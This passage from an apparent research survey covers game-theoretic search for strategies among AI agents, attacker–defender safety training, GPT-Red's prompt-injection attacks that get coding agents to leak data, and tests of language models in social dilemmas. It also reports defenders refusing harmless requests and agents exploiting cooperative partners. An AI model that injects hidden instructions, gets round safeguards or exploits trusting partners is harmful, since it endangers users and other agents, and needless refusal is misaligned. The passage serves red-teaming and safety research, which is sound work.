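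In the repository example, the double oracle never finds Reciprocate if the table starts with only Wait and Force. The equilibrium of that table is Force/Force, and the best response to an agent that always Forces is to Force, so the search stops immediately. Its answer is correct, but it misses the better equilibrium that comes with Reciprocate. Training against some other mix of Wait and Force would not help, because neither strategy reacts to what the other agent does, so Forcing on every merge is always the best response. Somebody has to think of Reciprocate, or design a search that rewards something other than the agent's own payoff.

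If the analyst adds Reciprocate by hand and then searches for a best response to it, the search should find a rule that Reciprocates for nine merges and Forces on the tenth, when the other agent can no longer retaliate. This rule earns 6.2 against Reciprocate. If both agents adopt it, each gets 5.7, but an agent that switches to Forcing from the ninth merge gets 5.9. Repeating the search from each new rule produces another that Forces one merge earlier, until both agents Force from the start. Each step gains 0.2 for the agent that takes it, but once the other follows, both get 0.3 less than before the step.

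This unravelling happens only if agents know which merge is the last. If every merge instead has a 10% chance of ending the session, sessions still average ten merges, and the payoffs in the table (a session's average total score divided by ten) stay the same. No strategy then earns more against Reciprocate than Reciprocate does. The way the simulator ends a session therefore affects whether the good equilibrium is still an equilibrium after a thorough search.

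### Choosing what to train against

Adding strategies does not steadily bring the analyst closer to an equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player game that Patrick Jordan and co-authors published in 2010. Strategies 1, 2 and 3 earn payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 respectively, whatever the opponent does. Strategy 4 earns 4 against strategy 1, 6 against strategy 2, 8 against strategy 3 and 4 against itself. The table shows what happens if the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order.

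| Strategies included | Equilibrium | Payoff to each player | Payoff from switching to 4 | Regret in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both play 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | both play 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | both play 3 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | both play 4 | 4 | – | 0 |

An analyst who stopped after three strategies would have a worse answer than one who stopped after the first. The analyst could not detect this from the restricted game, because regret measured within that game is zero at every stage. The order in which strategies are added matters a great deal. Starting from strategy 1, the double oracle would add strategy 4 next and finish.

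In PSRO, the analyst can vary this order by changing the *meta-strategy solver*, which uses the current payoff table to choose the mix of opponents for the next round of training. Several older methods are PSRO with a particular solver.

| Opponents chosen for training | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| the Nash equilibrium of the current game | double oracle |
| all strategies so far, equally often | fictitious play, which dates from 1951 |
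| only the newest strategy | iterated best response, also called self-play when the players are interchangeable |
| a mix that gives every strategy at least a minimum share | projected replicator dynamics |

PSRO's inventors argued that training only against the current equilibrium overfits to it. The new strategy learns to beat the few opponents in the equilibrium and may do badly against everything else. What was learned in one round can also be lost in the next because the opponents have changed completely. Keeping a minimum share of every old strategy among the training opponents reduces both problems. Jordan and co-authors had already found that, in a simple auction game, even adding some strategies at random could speed up the search considerably.

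One solver does guarantee that regret never rises. It trains against whichever profile of the included strategies has the lowest regret in the full game. In Jordan's example, that profile is both players using strategy 1, so the regret would stay at 3 until strategy 4 was added. But computing regret in the full game requires the best responses that the analyst is searching for. Experiments have also found that this solver can make slower progress than others. Nobody yet knows which solver is best for a given game, and some published comparisons are unreliable because they scored different methods with different solvers.

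### Language models that write the strategies

A neural network trained by PSRO is hard to inspect, and training it may take millions of simulated games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network with a program written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each round, the model receives the rules of the game and either the code of the opponents in the current equilibrium or a description of that code. It then writes a program to beat those opponents. In one version, the model rewrites a losing program up to ten times, using the program's score as feedback. In another, an evolutionary system called AlphaEvolve mutates many programs in parallel and keeps the best.

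Hennes and colleagues ran 20 rounds on rock-paper-scissors, repeated for 1,000 throws, and tested the results against 43 programs from old competitions. Random play can't be beaten in this game, but it also doesn't exploit predictable opponents. The scores below are points per match.

| Method | Average result | Heaviest average loss to any one opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Program, rewritten after losses | 159.8 | 37.7 |
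| Program, evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Program, written without information on opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| Neural network (standard PSRO) | −108.9 | 423.2 |
| Language model choosing every move | 193.2 | 67.2 |

Programs written without information about the opponents did well on average but lost very heavily to at least one. Showing the model only the opponents with substantial weight in the equilibrium generally gave worse results than showing it the top five. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often put nearly all its weight on the newest program, so the model wrote a program tailored narrowly to beating that one. PSRO's inventors warned about this same overfitting.

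In a small version of poker played for 100 hands, the evolved programs lost by 4.4 to an opponent playing a near-perfect equilibrium strategy, while the neural networks lost by 58.4. The evolved programs also averaged 49.3 against the three test opponents, compared with 39.8 for the equilibrium strategy. They did better because they won far more from the opponent that never folds, although they won less from the one that always folds when it can.

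A strategy's heaviest loss to a fixed set of opponents is only a lower limit on how badly it can lose. Nobody searched for an opponent designed to beat the final programs, and three poker opponents are very few. Gemini's training data probably also included material on rock-paper-scissors strategies, as Hennes and colleagues acknowledge. That is a weakness in a benchmark but may help a safety analyst, because a model trained on text about reciprocity can propose it without discovering it by trial and error. The models in the study by Willis and colleagues wrote retaliating programs when asked only for a cooperative attitude. Asking a model for a wide range of plausible strategies would therefore probably have put Reciprocate in the repository's table, even though a best-response search starting from Wait and Force never would. The analyst could also read a program's code to see whether it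 Forces on the last merge.

Language models can also improve the search procedure. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had AlphaEvolve rewrite the code of PSRO's meta-strategy solver. They scored each version on four small games by its *exploitability*, the average amount a player could gain by switching to a best response. They then tested the best-scoring version on 14 other games. Compared with solvers designed by people, it ranked in the top three on all 18 games and first on 12.

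Li and colleagues then removed parts of the winning code to see which ones mattered. Some of its elaborate machinery did nothing for new games. They kept a simple core, which first compares each strategy's expected payoff $u_s$ with the average over all the strategies found so far:

$$g_s = u_s - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j.$$

The solver repeats this comparison many times, adds up the results for each strategy, and gives each strategy with a positive total a share of the mix proportional to that total. On a typical new game, this simpler solver had about 13% lower exploitability than the original, and it ranked in the top three on all 18 games.

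These results come from a single run of the evolutionary search, on games small enough to compute every best response and payoff exactly. Neither can be computed exactly in a simulation with language-model agents, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over.

A language model can also write the test cases. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets up a zero-sum game between programs that solve routing and packing problems and programs that generate hard instances of them. Each new program is an approximate best response to a mix of the other side's programs. The resulting solvers did better on unfamiliar problems than solvers that the same search had developed on a fixed set of cases. Safety researchers have applied much the same idea to harmful requests.

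### Training an attacker against a defender

*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Developers usually collect successful attacks on a language model, train the model to resist them, and repeat this when people find new ones. In game-theoretic terms, the model learns a best response to past attackers. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) instead models red-teaming as a game over several rounds of dialogue, in which a red team of language models tries to elicit toxic text from a blue team that tries to stay helpful and harmless.

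*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes training one model to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request so that the defender will handle it wrongly, the defender replies, and a separate judge model scores the reply. The core rewards are zero-sum. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the defender loses points for refusing those, so it can't win by refusing everything.

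Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of an idealised version of this game, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. Suppose the judge scores safe replies at zero or more and a plain refusal at zero. The defender can guarantee an average of zero by always refusing, so its average at equilibrium is at least zero. If any prompt produced an average below zero, the attacker would gain by switching to it, which is impossible at equilibrium.

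The proof does not rule out a defender that usually replies safely to a prompt but occasionally does not. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by requiring the defender to play a best response to each prompt separately, including prompts the attacker never uses. Every reply the defender might give must then score at least zero, because the defender could otherwise improve its score by refusing instead.

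Both theorems describe an endpoint that training is unlikely to reach. They assume the players can choose any prompt and any reply, but in practice the defender trains only on the prompts its attacker writes. "Safe" also means only that the judge model scores the reply as safe.

Wen and colleagues used separate models for the attacker and defender because, they argued, opposite goals pull a shared model's parameters in conflicting directions. They trained the two in turn, freezing one while the other learned. Ordinary models often refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first trained the attacker on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request. They report in their conclusion that what the attacker later discovers depends heavily on this initial training and on the attacker model's capability.

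*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) also uses separate models, and argues against zero-sum rewards. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. In the paper's version, the attacker wins if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to disguise one kind of request as the other. The judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring each one, because language models are better at comparing replies than at scoring them. The choice of payoff matters as much here as in the repository, because the attacker will find whatever behaviour the payoff rewards.

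Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues each tested whether it helps to let the attacker keep learning, by comparing their full method with training only the defender against fixed attacks or a fixed attacker. The table gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests that drew a harmful reply on one benchmark, and the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered on another.

| Training | Liu: harmful replies | Liu: harmless requests answered | Wen: harmful replies | Wen: harmless requests answered |
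|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 74.2 | 95.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |
| Defender alone | 50.5 | 96.9 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
| Attacker and defender | 37.2 | 96.3 | 19.8 | 94.5 |

In the study by Liu and colleagues, harmful replies were less common with an adapting attacker than with a fixed one. Wen and colleagues found the opposite, but their defender refused many more harmless requests when the attacker was fixed. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues used a static set of attacks as the fixed opponent, while Wen and colleagues used an attacker that had already had its initial training. The studies also used models of different sizes (14 billion and 7 billion parameters) and different judges, so their results can't be compared directly.

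The judge is a particular concern in the results of Wen and colleagues, because the model that scored their main safety tests had also supplied the training reward. On one of those tests, harmful replies fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. When they tried five automated attack methods with a different judge, GPT-4o, harmful replies ranged from 11% to 55% depending on the method, compared with 44% to 75% for the original model. This is still a clear improvement, but those rates are much less reassuring than 2.3%. Liu and colleagues also found improvements under automated attacks, using independent judges.

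Attackers that plan over several turns of conversation remain very effective. Against the 7-billion-parameter model trained by Wen and colleagues, such an attacker succeeded on 85.4% of harmful requests when at least one of ten approaches had to work, down from 94.9%. Of all individual attempts, 43.0% succeeded, down from 50.7%. Liu and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 88% to 80% for a model of the same size and from 76% to 66% for the larger one.

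### Many defenders instead of one

An attacker trained against one fixed defender tends to find one tactic and repeat it. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker this way, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic. When the defender learned too, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker at OpenAI that specialises in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads during a task, such as a web page or a file. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was also learning. They therefore trained it against a varied population of defenders, so that it had to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. As with PSRO's broader training mixes, the aim is to stop a strategy from overfitting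 to one opponent. Training the attacker took about as much computation as the main reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which made it the largest safety training run documented at the time.

The defender's reward depended on both completing its original task and resisting the attack. The attacker could change only one designated part of what the defender read, and received no reward if it changed anything else. It could test attacks on the defender before submitting one.

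OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red attacked this model in scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks in one difficult class, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had not trained against a strong automated attacker. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people had written for the competition.

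The model did less well on harder tests that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training. These included the strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks and whole categories of task, such as agentic coding. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. Grading errors and ambiguous cases prevent any model from reaching 100% on some of these tests. An analyst who had used only the human-written attacks would have concluded that the problem was solved. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks that take several turns.

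### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds a harmful strategy that works repeatedly in the simulator, the strategy exists there, and the remaining question is whether the simulator resembles the real setting. A failed search is much weaker evidence that no such strategy exists, because the largest gain it finds is only a lower bound on a profile's true regret. A search that gets stuck gives the same result as a search run at equilibrium. Ke and colleagues measure progress towards equilibrium with approximate best responses, so their measure has the same weakness.

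How strongly a failed search for attacks is evidence of safety depends on the searcher. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and the same ten tasks, which involved getting a coding agent to leak data. The two models made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red found attacks on harder ones. Testing with GPT-5.5 alone would have made the agent look safer than it was.

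The number of attempts also matters. If 300 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the attacker's success rate on such tasks is below about 1%. But an attacker with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The 1% bound also applies only to the attacker tested, and a different one may have a much higher success rate.

The double oracle and PSRO can also fail because they search for strategies with high payoffs. They will miss a strategy that breaks many merges but gives its user slightly less than the equilibrium payoff. Wellman and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that changing what the oracle maximises can steer a search towards equilibria with chosen properties. In the repository, the analyst could search for the strategy that causes the most failing merges while keeping its user's payoff within, say, 0.5 of the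 equilibrium payoff. Some user may well run such an agent, because the loss is too small to notice.

Before relying on a search that found nothing, the analyst should test the same method on a problem with a known answer. For example, against Reciprocate in a session of exactly ten merges, a rule that Forces only on the last merge gains 0.2. If the method misses this rule, it is unlikely to find subtler ones.

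## Testing language models in social dilemmas

Estimating payoffs can take thousands of sessions, and most researchers who put language models into games skip that step. They pick a standard game, fix its payoffs in advance, describe it to a model and record what the model chooses. For the repository, a researcher would show two copies of a model the payoffs 6, 8, 2 and 3, or a story that implies them, and count how often both Wait.

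The count measures behaviour but not whether it is stable. If both copies Wait in 80% of sessions, either user could still gain 2 points per merge by switching to an agent that Forces. The payoffs are also assumptions, so the test shows how a model behaves when someone describes a Prisoner's Dilemma to it, not whether real coding agents face one. Its great advantage is that it needs only one question per player instead of a long simulation, so researchers can cover many models and situations.

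### From a catalogue of risks to 1,535 scenarios

GT-HarmBench applies this shortcut to AI safety. Cobben and colleagues had GPT-5.1 pick out the 604 strategic risks from 1,612 catalogued ones and match each to several games, which gave 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game. GPT-5.1 then wrote a scenario for each pair, once from each side's point of view. Each scenario describes in words how good or bad each of the four outcomes would be and ends with a choice between two actions. GPT-5.1 also gave each outcome a number between −10 and 10, which the standard version of the test uses only for scoring.

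In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a psychiatrist runs a drug trial at one hospital while a colleague runs the same trial at another. Each can explain every risk to patients and recruit slowly, or cut corners and recruit fast. If only one cuts corners, that doctor gains bonuses and influence, while the other risks losing future grants. If both cut corners, patients may come to harm and both doctors risk a scandal.

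Finally, GPT-5.1 scored each scenario from 0 to 10 for realism and for how well it fitted the intended game, and Cobben and colleagues kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 on both. They include 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken, 317 Stag Hunts, 180 Coordination games and 141 Battles of the Sexes. The other 28 are sanity checks called No Conflict, in which one action is best for everybody.

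One model therefore sorted the risks, wrote the stories and graded its own work. In a small human check, two members of the research team read 30 scenarios and named the game in each. They agreed with each other on 26, but this doesn't directly measure how often they agreed with GPT-5.1. A program also confirmed that the payoffs in 1,530 scenarios are in the right order, but it did not check the stories.

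Each model plays both sides of a scenario in separate conversations. A pair of choices counts as socially optimal if it gives the highest possible $r + c$, the sum of the two players' payoffs. In all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, mutual cooperation has the highest total because $2R > T + S$. In Chicken, $2R$ and $T + S$ are often equal or nearly equal, so the result can depend on the exact payoffs GPT-5.1 chose. When Cobben and colleagues redrew the payoffs at random without changing their order, the average score fell by 8 points, entirely because of Chicken. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

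Like the price of anarchy, the score leaves out harm to anyone who isn't a player, such as the patients in the drug trial.

### What 15 models chose

Across 15 models, 61% of the paired choices were socially optimal. The table gives this percentage for eight of the models, with unreadable answers counted as failures.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
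| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 70 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 84 | 81 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 88 | 72 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 31 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 85 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 87 | 26 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 20 | 35 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 44 | 38 | 33 |
| *Average of all 15* | 47 | 77 | 57 | 61 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both copies cooperated 47% of the time and both defected 32% of the time. In the remaining games, only one copy defected or an answer was unreadable. Models did better in Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for each player as well as for the pair. The two copies chose the same option in 80% of Coordination games but only 47% of Battle of the Sexes games.

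More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-4o, from 2024, beat GPT-5.2 overall. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 tied on 63% but cooperated in different games. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in most Stag Hunts and few Prisoner's Dilemmas, as a self-interested player who trusts its partner would. GPT-5.2 did the opposite, which self-interest can't explain, because cooperation is a best response to a cooperator in a Stag Hunt but is never a best response in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

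Chance explains little of this. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the 15 models five times on each of 278 scenarios, 92% of the outcomes matched the most common one for that model and scenario. A bigger problem is that all 15 models now have newer successors. Providers had withdrawn two of them, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, before the repeat runs.

Behaviour can vary widely between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 abstract games, with up to 20 rounds per game. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Model size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

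Affonso calls these differences "strategic personalities", but the ranking of models depends on the test. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about 56% of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories of GT-HarmBench, two copies of GPT-5 Nano both cooperated 49% of the time, and two copies of Gemini 3 Pro did so only 9% of the time. Affonso's games were abstract and repeated, while the stories describe a single high-stakes choice, so neither result shows how cooperative a model is in general.

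### How the description changes the choice

Cobben and colleagues tested several changes to the description, first adding the numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories. Averaged over 14 models, the share of socially optimal outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points and the share of Nash equilibria rose by 7.7. The optimal share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, but barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

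They then removed the stories and showed only a table of payoffs for "Action A" and "Action B". In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 91% of outcomes were now the equilibrium, in which both copies defect. Claude Opus 4.5 went from cooperating in nearly every story to defecting every time it saw only the table. Results in Chicken hardly changed on average, perhaps because a cautious player swerves with or without a story.

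The cooperation may have been a superficial habit triggered by certain kinds of story. Or the models may have been responding to things in the stories that the payoffs leave out. A model that cares about the patients in the drug trial isn't really in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it loses its reason to cooperate when the patients are removed. The version with both a story and numbers helps to separate these explanations because it keeps the patients. Concern for them therefore can't fully explain why the GPT-5 models cooperated less once they saw numbers. It remains a good explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated in the stories with or without numbers and much less in the bare tables.

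The models' written reasoning fits either explanation. Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label 12,255 reasoning traces from four models. Traces that justified a choice by the player's own payoff were 27 percentage points less common among optimal outcomes than among the others, and appeals to total welfare were 21 points more common. These differences do not establish that the reasoning caused the choices.

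The order of the options matters when players need to match. With explicit payoffs, models picked the same option in about 85% of Coordination games. Many did so by choosing the first one listed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to choose between standards called Alpha and Beta, reasoned that Alpha came first and that the other side would notice this too. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the options, matching fell by 10.5 percentage points on average. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 52%, about chance level, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 3 to 6 points. Two deployed agents may well see the same options in different orders, so the 85% figure probably overstates how well the weaker models would coordinate.

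### Promises, contracts and advice

GT-HarmBench also tests five *mechanisms*, or changes to the rules of interaction. For six models, Cobben and colleagues added a sentence or two to each story in one of these forms:

- a message in which the other party promises to take a certain action
- a binding contract that commits the other party to it
- a contract that penalises either side for breaking it
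- a payment from the other party for cooperating
- a recommendation from a trusted mediator

All five mechanisms raised the share of socially optimal outcomes, which was 62% without them. The gains ranged from 3 percentage points for the binding contract to 31 for the mediator.

In Chicken, however, the binding contract raised the crash rate from 6% to 38%, and the message raised it to 26%. Each player read in the added text that the other had committed to swerving, so its best response was to go straight. Because both copies received the same assurance, both went straight and crashed.

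This would be a serious danger in any system that gives such assurances to both sides, but it reveals little about contracts, because the experiment tests how a model reacts to a sentence about a contract that the game doesn't enforce. A contract that really bound the other party to swerve would have made a crash impossible. The mediator's large gain also partly reflects willingness to follow advice, because the added sentence recommends the cooperative action outright. A model this willing might also follow a mediator that gives bad advice.

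### Groups that share a resource or a risk

GT-HarmBench involves two players and one decision. An older test, GovSim, lets a group act, see the results and talk over several rounds. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a model share a lake for 12 months, starting with 100 tonnes of fish. Every month, the agents privately chose how much to catch, saw what everyone had taken, and discussed it. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tonnes, but if less than 5 tonnes was left, the stock collapsed permanently. Two other scenarios used the same arithmetic for a pasture and a polluted river.

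With a full lake, the group can take 50 tonnes a month forever, or 10 per agent. Suppose one agent takes 20 instead. The stock recovers only to 80 tonnes, and to refill the lake the next month, the group has to cut its catch to 30, or 6 each. Even though the greedy agent shares equally in this cut, it gets 26 tonnes over the two months instead of 20, while each of the others gets 16.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs in each of three scenarios. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource from running out for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Many models exhausted it in the first month, so each agent got about 20 units when it could have had 120 over the year. Among the four most successful models, agents overused the resource 22% more when they could not talk.

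Much of the failure seems to have come from poor planning, not selfishness. When Piatti and colleagues asked models separately how much to harvest, with no group to compete against, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Survival increased by four months on average when the models were reminded what would happen if everyone took too much. The researchers link this to a form of moral reasoning in which people ask "what if everybody did that?" But the reminder also contained the exact sustainable limit, so it may have helped because the models no longer had to calculate that limit themselves.

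Newer models fail in a different way. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120 units, the players kept what they had left. Otherwise they all lost it with probability $p$.

Each player keeps 20 for certain if everybody pays a fair share of 20, and expects to keep $40(1-p)$ if nobody pays. Paying is therefore better for the group only if $p$ is above one half. Everybody paying nothing is a Nash equilibrium for every $p$. When $p$ is at least one half, there are also equilibria in which the pool reaches exactly 120 and no player pays more than $40p$.

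Across 3,950 games with five models, contributions hardly changed with the risk. Four models paid close to the fair share at every risk above zero. Three of those four and the fifth model also paid when the risk was zero and the money protected nothing. Extreme caution could explain paying at a 10% risk, but not at zero. The table shows payoffs averaged over 11 risk levels from 0 to 1, and the best possible average is 25.5.

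| Model | Units paid at zero risk | Same, if the prompt says only own payoff matters | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

Groups that never gave anything would have averaged 20, and no model did better. Grok 4.20 always reached the target, but it gave away nearly everything that reaching the target was meant to protect. A test that recorded only how often groups reached the target would rank it joint first.

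Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless contributions at zero risk. But at a 10% risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still contributed about 20, and only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk (7.7) to the fair share at high risk (20.1). When Huynh and colleagues asked the models separately which plan had the higher expected payoff, three of them were mostly right, and their answers changed correctly with the risk, but they often didn't play accordingly. This differs from GovSim, where agents often couldn't work out the sustainable amount.

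### Self-play and cross-play

Most of the results so far come from self-play, in which a model plays with copies of itself, but deployed agents will often meet other models. The stories in GT-HarmBench do not identify the other player, so Cobben and colleagues could calculate cross-play results by pairing one model's recorded answers with another's. Socially optimal outcomes were 6 points less common on average than in self-play, and 13 points less common in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

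The most cooperative models' scores fell the most between self-play and cross-play. Across all games, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 88% to 67%, while Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 35% to 39%. The correlation between a model's self-play score and its change in cross-play was −0.98, but this is largely arithmetic, because a model that doesn't know its partner makes the same choices in both tests and only its partners' choices differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 98% to about 54% because its partners cooperated roughly that often on average.

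Partners that can react to one another may do worse. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), several large models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When any of them played a smaller model that usually defected, both ended up defecting. Huynh and colleagues found that a single unreliable partner can also make a larger group fail. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the payment target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could make up the shortfall because they paid slightly more than they needed to.

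Mixed groups also provide the payoffs needed for an empirical game. Huynh and colleagues estimated what each model earns in every mixture of two models, then simulated a population in which agents copy more successful ones. An agent compares itself with another at random and switches to the other's model with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta f}},$$

where $\Delta f$ is how much more the other earns. Within any one group, whoever pays less earns more. In a population of six, which forms a single group, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B. At a 90% risk, groups chosen by selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixes into many groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because an agent that ruins its group's chances now does worse than agents in other groups. The winner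 could change when the researchers removed one of the candidate models, so the result is specific to these five.

Self-play can also lower a model's results, because copies tend to make the same choice even when they need to make different ones. In GT-HarmBench, pairing different models improved results in the Battle of the Sexes by 6 points, because two copies often each choose their own preferred option.

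Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, studied copies directly. They told each of 13 models that the other players were running the same model, gave it the payoffs, and asked it to maximise its own reward in a single round without communication. Let $a$ be the players' total payoff, $N$ the total at the worst symmetric equilibrium, $O$ the best possible total and $W$ the worst. The score is

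$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N, \\[2mm] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N. \end{cases}$$

In the concert game from the first section, two players who randomise separately get a total of 2.4 on average, so $N = 2.4$. If both go to Bach, they get 5 in total and score 1. If each goes to their own favourite, they get nothing and score −1.

In about 53,000 games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium in nearly every kind of two-player game, and Gemini reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven kinds. The 11 open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, did well when they had to choose the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones. The two larger models may have used their positions as Player 1 and Player 2 to decide who took which action. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in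 Large Language Models* provides some evidence for this. In a Battle of the Sexes, 11 of 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the option that the first player preferred. That option was also listed first, so the listing order could be the real cause.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where zero means mutual defection. This is much more cooperation than Cobben and colleagues found with bare payoff tables. Luna may have cooperated more because it was told that the other player was a copy, which some decision theorists consider a reason to cooperate. But the two studies used different models and prompts, and Sinishaw and colleagues included the sentence about copies in every game, so its effect is unknown.

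Copies did much worse in teams. When two teams of two or three agents had three actions each, most models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game. Sinishaw and colleagues left Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games because of cost, so this weakness has been shown only in small open models.

### Cooperating with an unknown partner

Claude Opus 4.5 scores highest on GT-HarmBench because it nearly always cooperates without knowing who the other player is. Whether this is safe depends on the game. In Chicken, yielding is the best response to an aggressive partner and prevents a crash. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a defector gives a player its worst outcome. For example, if a defence minister accepts limits on autonomous weapons while a rival builds them, the rival's build-up continues, and the rival may gain more from it because of the minister's restraint.

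In the repository, a single-round test can't distinguish Wait from Reciprocate, because both begin by Waiting. Over ten merges against an agent that Forces, however, Wait earns 1 less per merge than it would by Forcing from the start, while Reciprocate earns only 0.1 less. To find out which of the two strategies a model follows, the analyst has to pair it with an agent that Forces and observe more than one merge.

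*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports tournaments in which 24 agents played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and agents with higher scores became more numerous. OpenAI's models were consistently more cooperative than Google's and did very badly in hostile conditions. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated them along with nearly every other rival. Claude 3 Haiku cooperated even more than OpenAI's models and was the quickest to forgive, yet it outperformed OpenAI's model head-to-head. These are old models, but the result shows that a high rate of cooperation doesn't by itself make an agent easy to exploit.

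A group of agents can be exploited by one of its own members. Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents that had already spent three months together. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, a difference of only three runs in 15, and in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) reports that agents that build trust and then gradually take more can quickly destabilise a group. Cooperative models may also soon fall out of use if users replace agents that others exploit. In *CoopEval* (2026), more cooperative models such as GPT-4o die out as the population adapts, and everyone's payoffs fall.

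Models also differ in whether they cooperate in the last round, when nobody can punish a defection. In Affonso's ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth. An analyst who looked only at the first nine rounds would have thought the two models fairly similar. A partner that knows a model tends to defect in the last round can protect itself by leaving nothing valuable until then.

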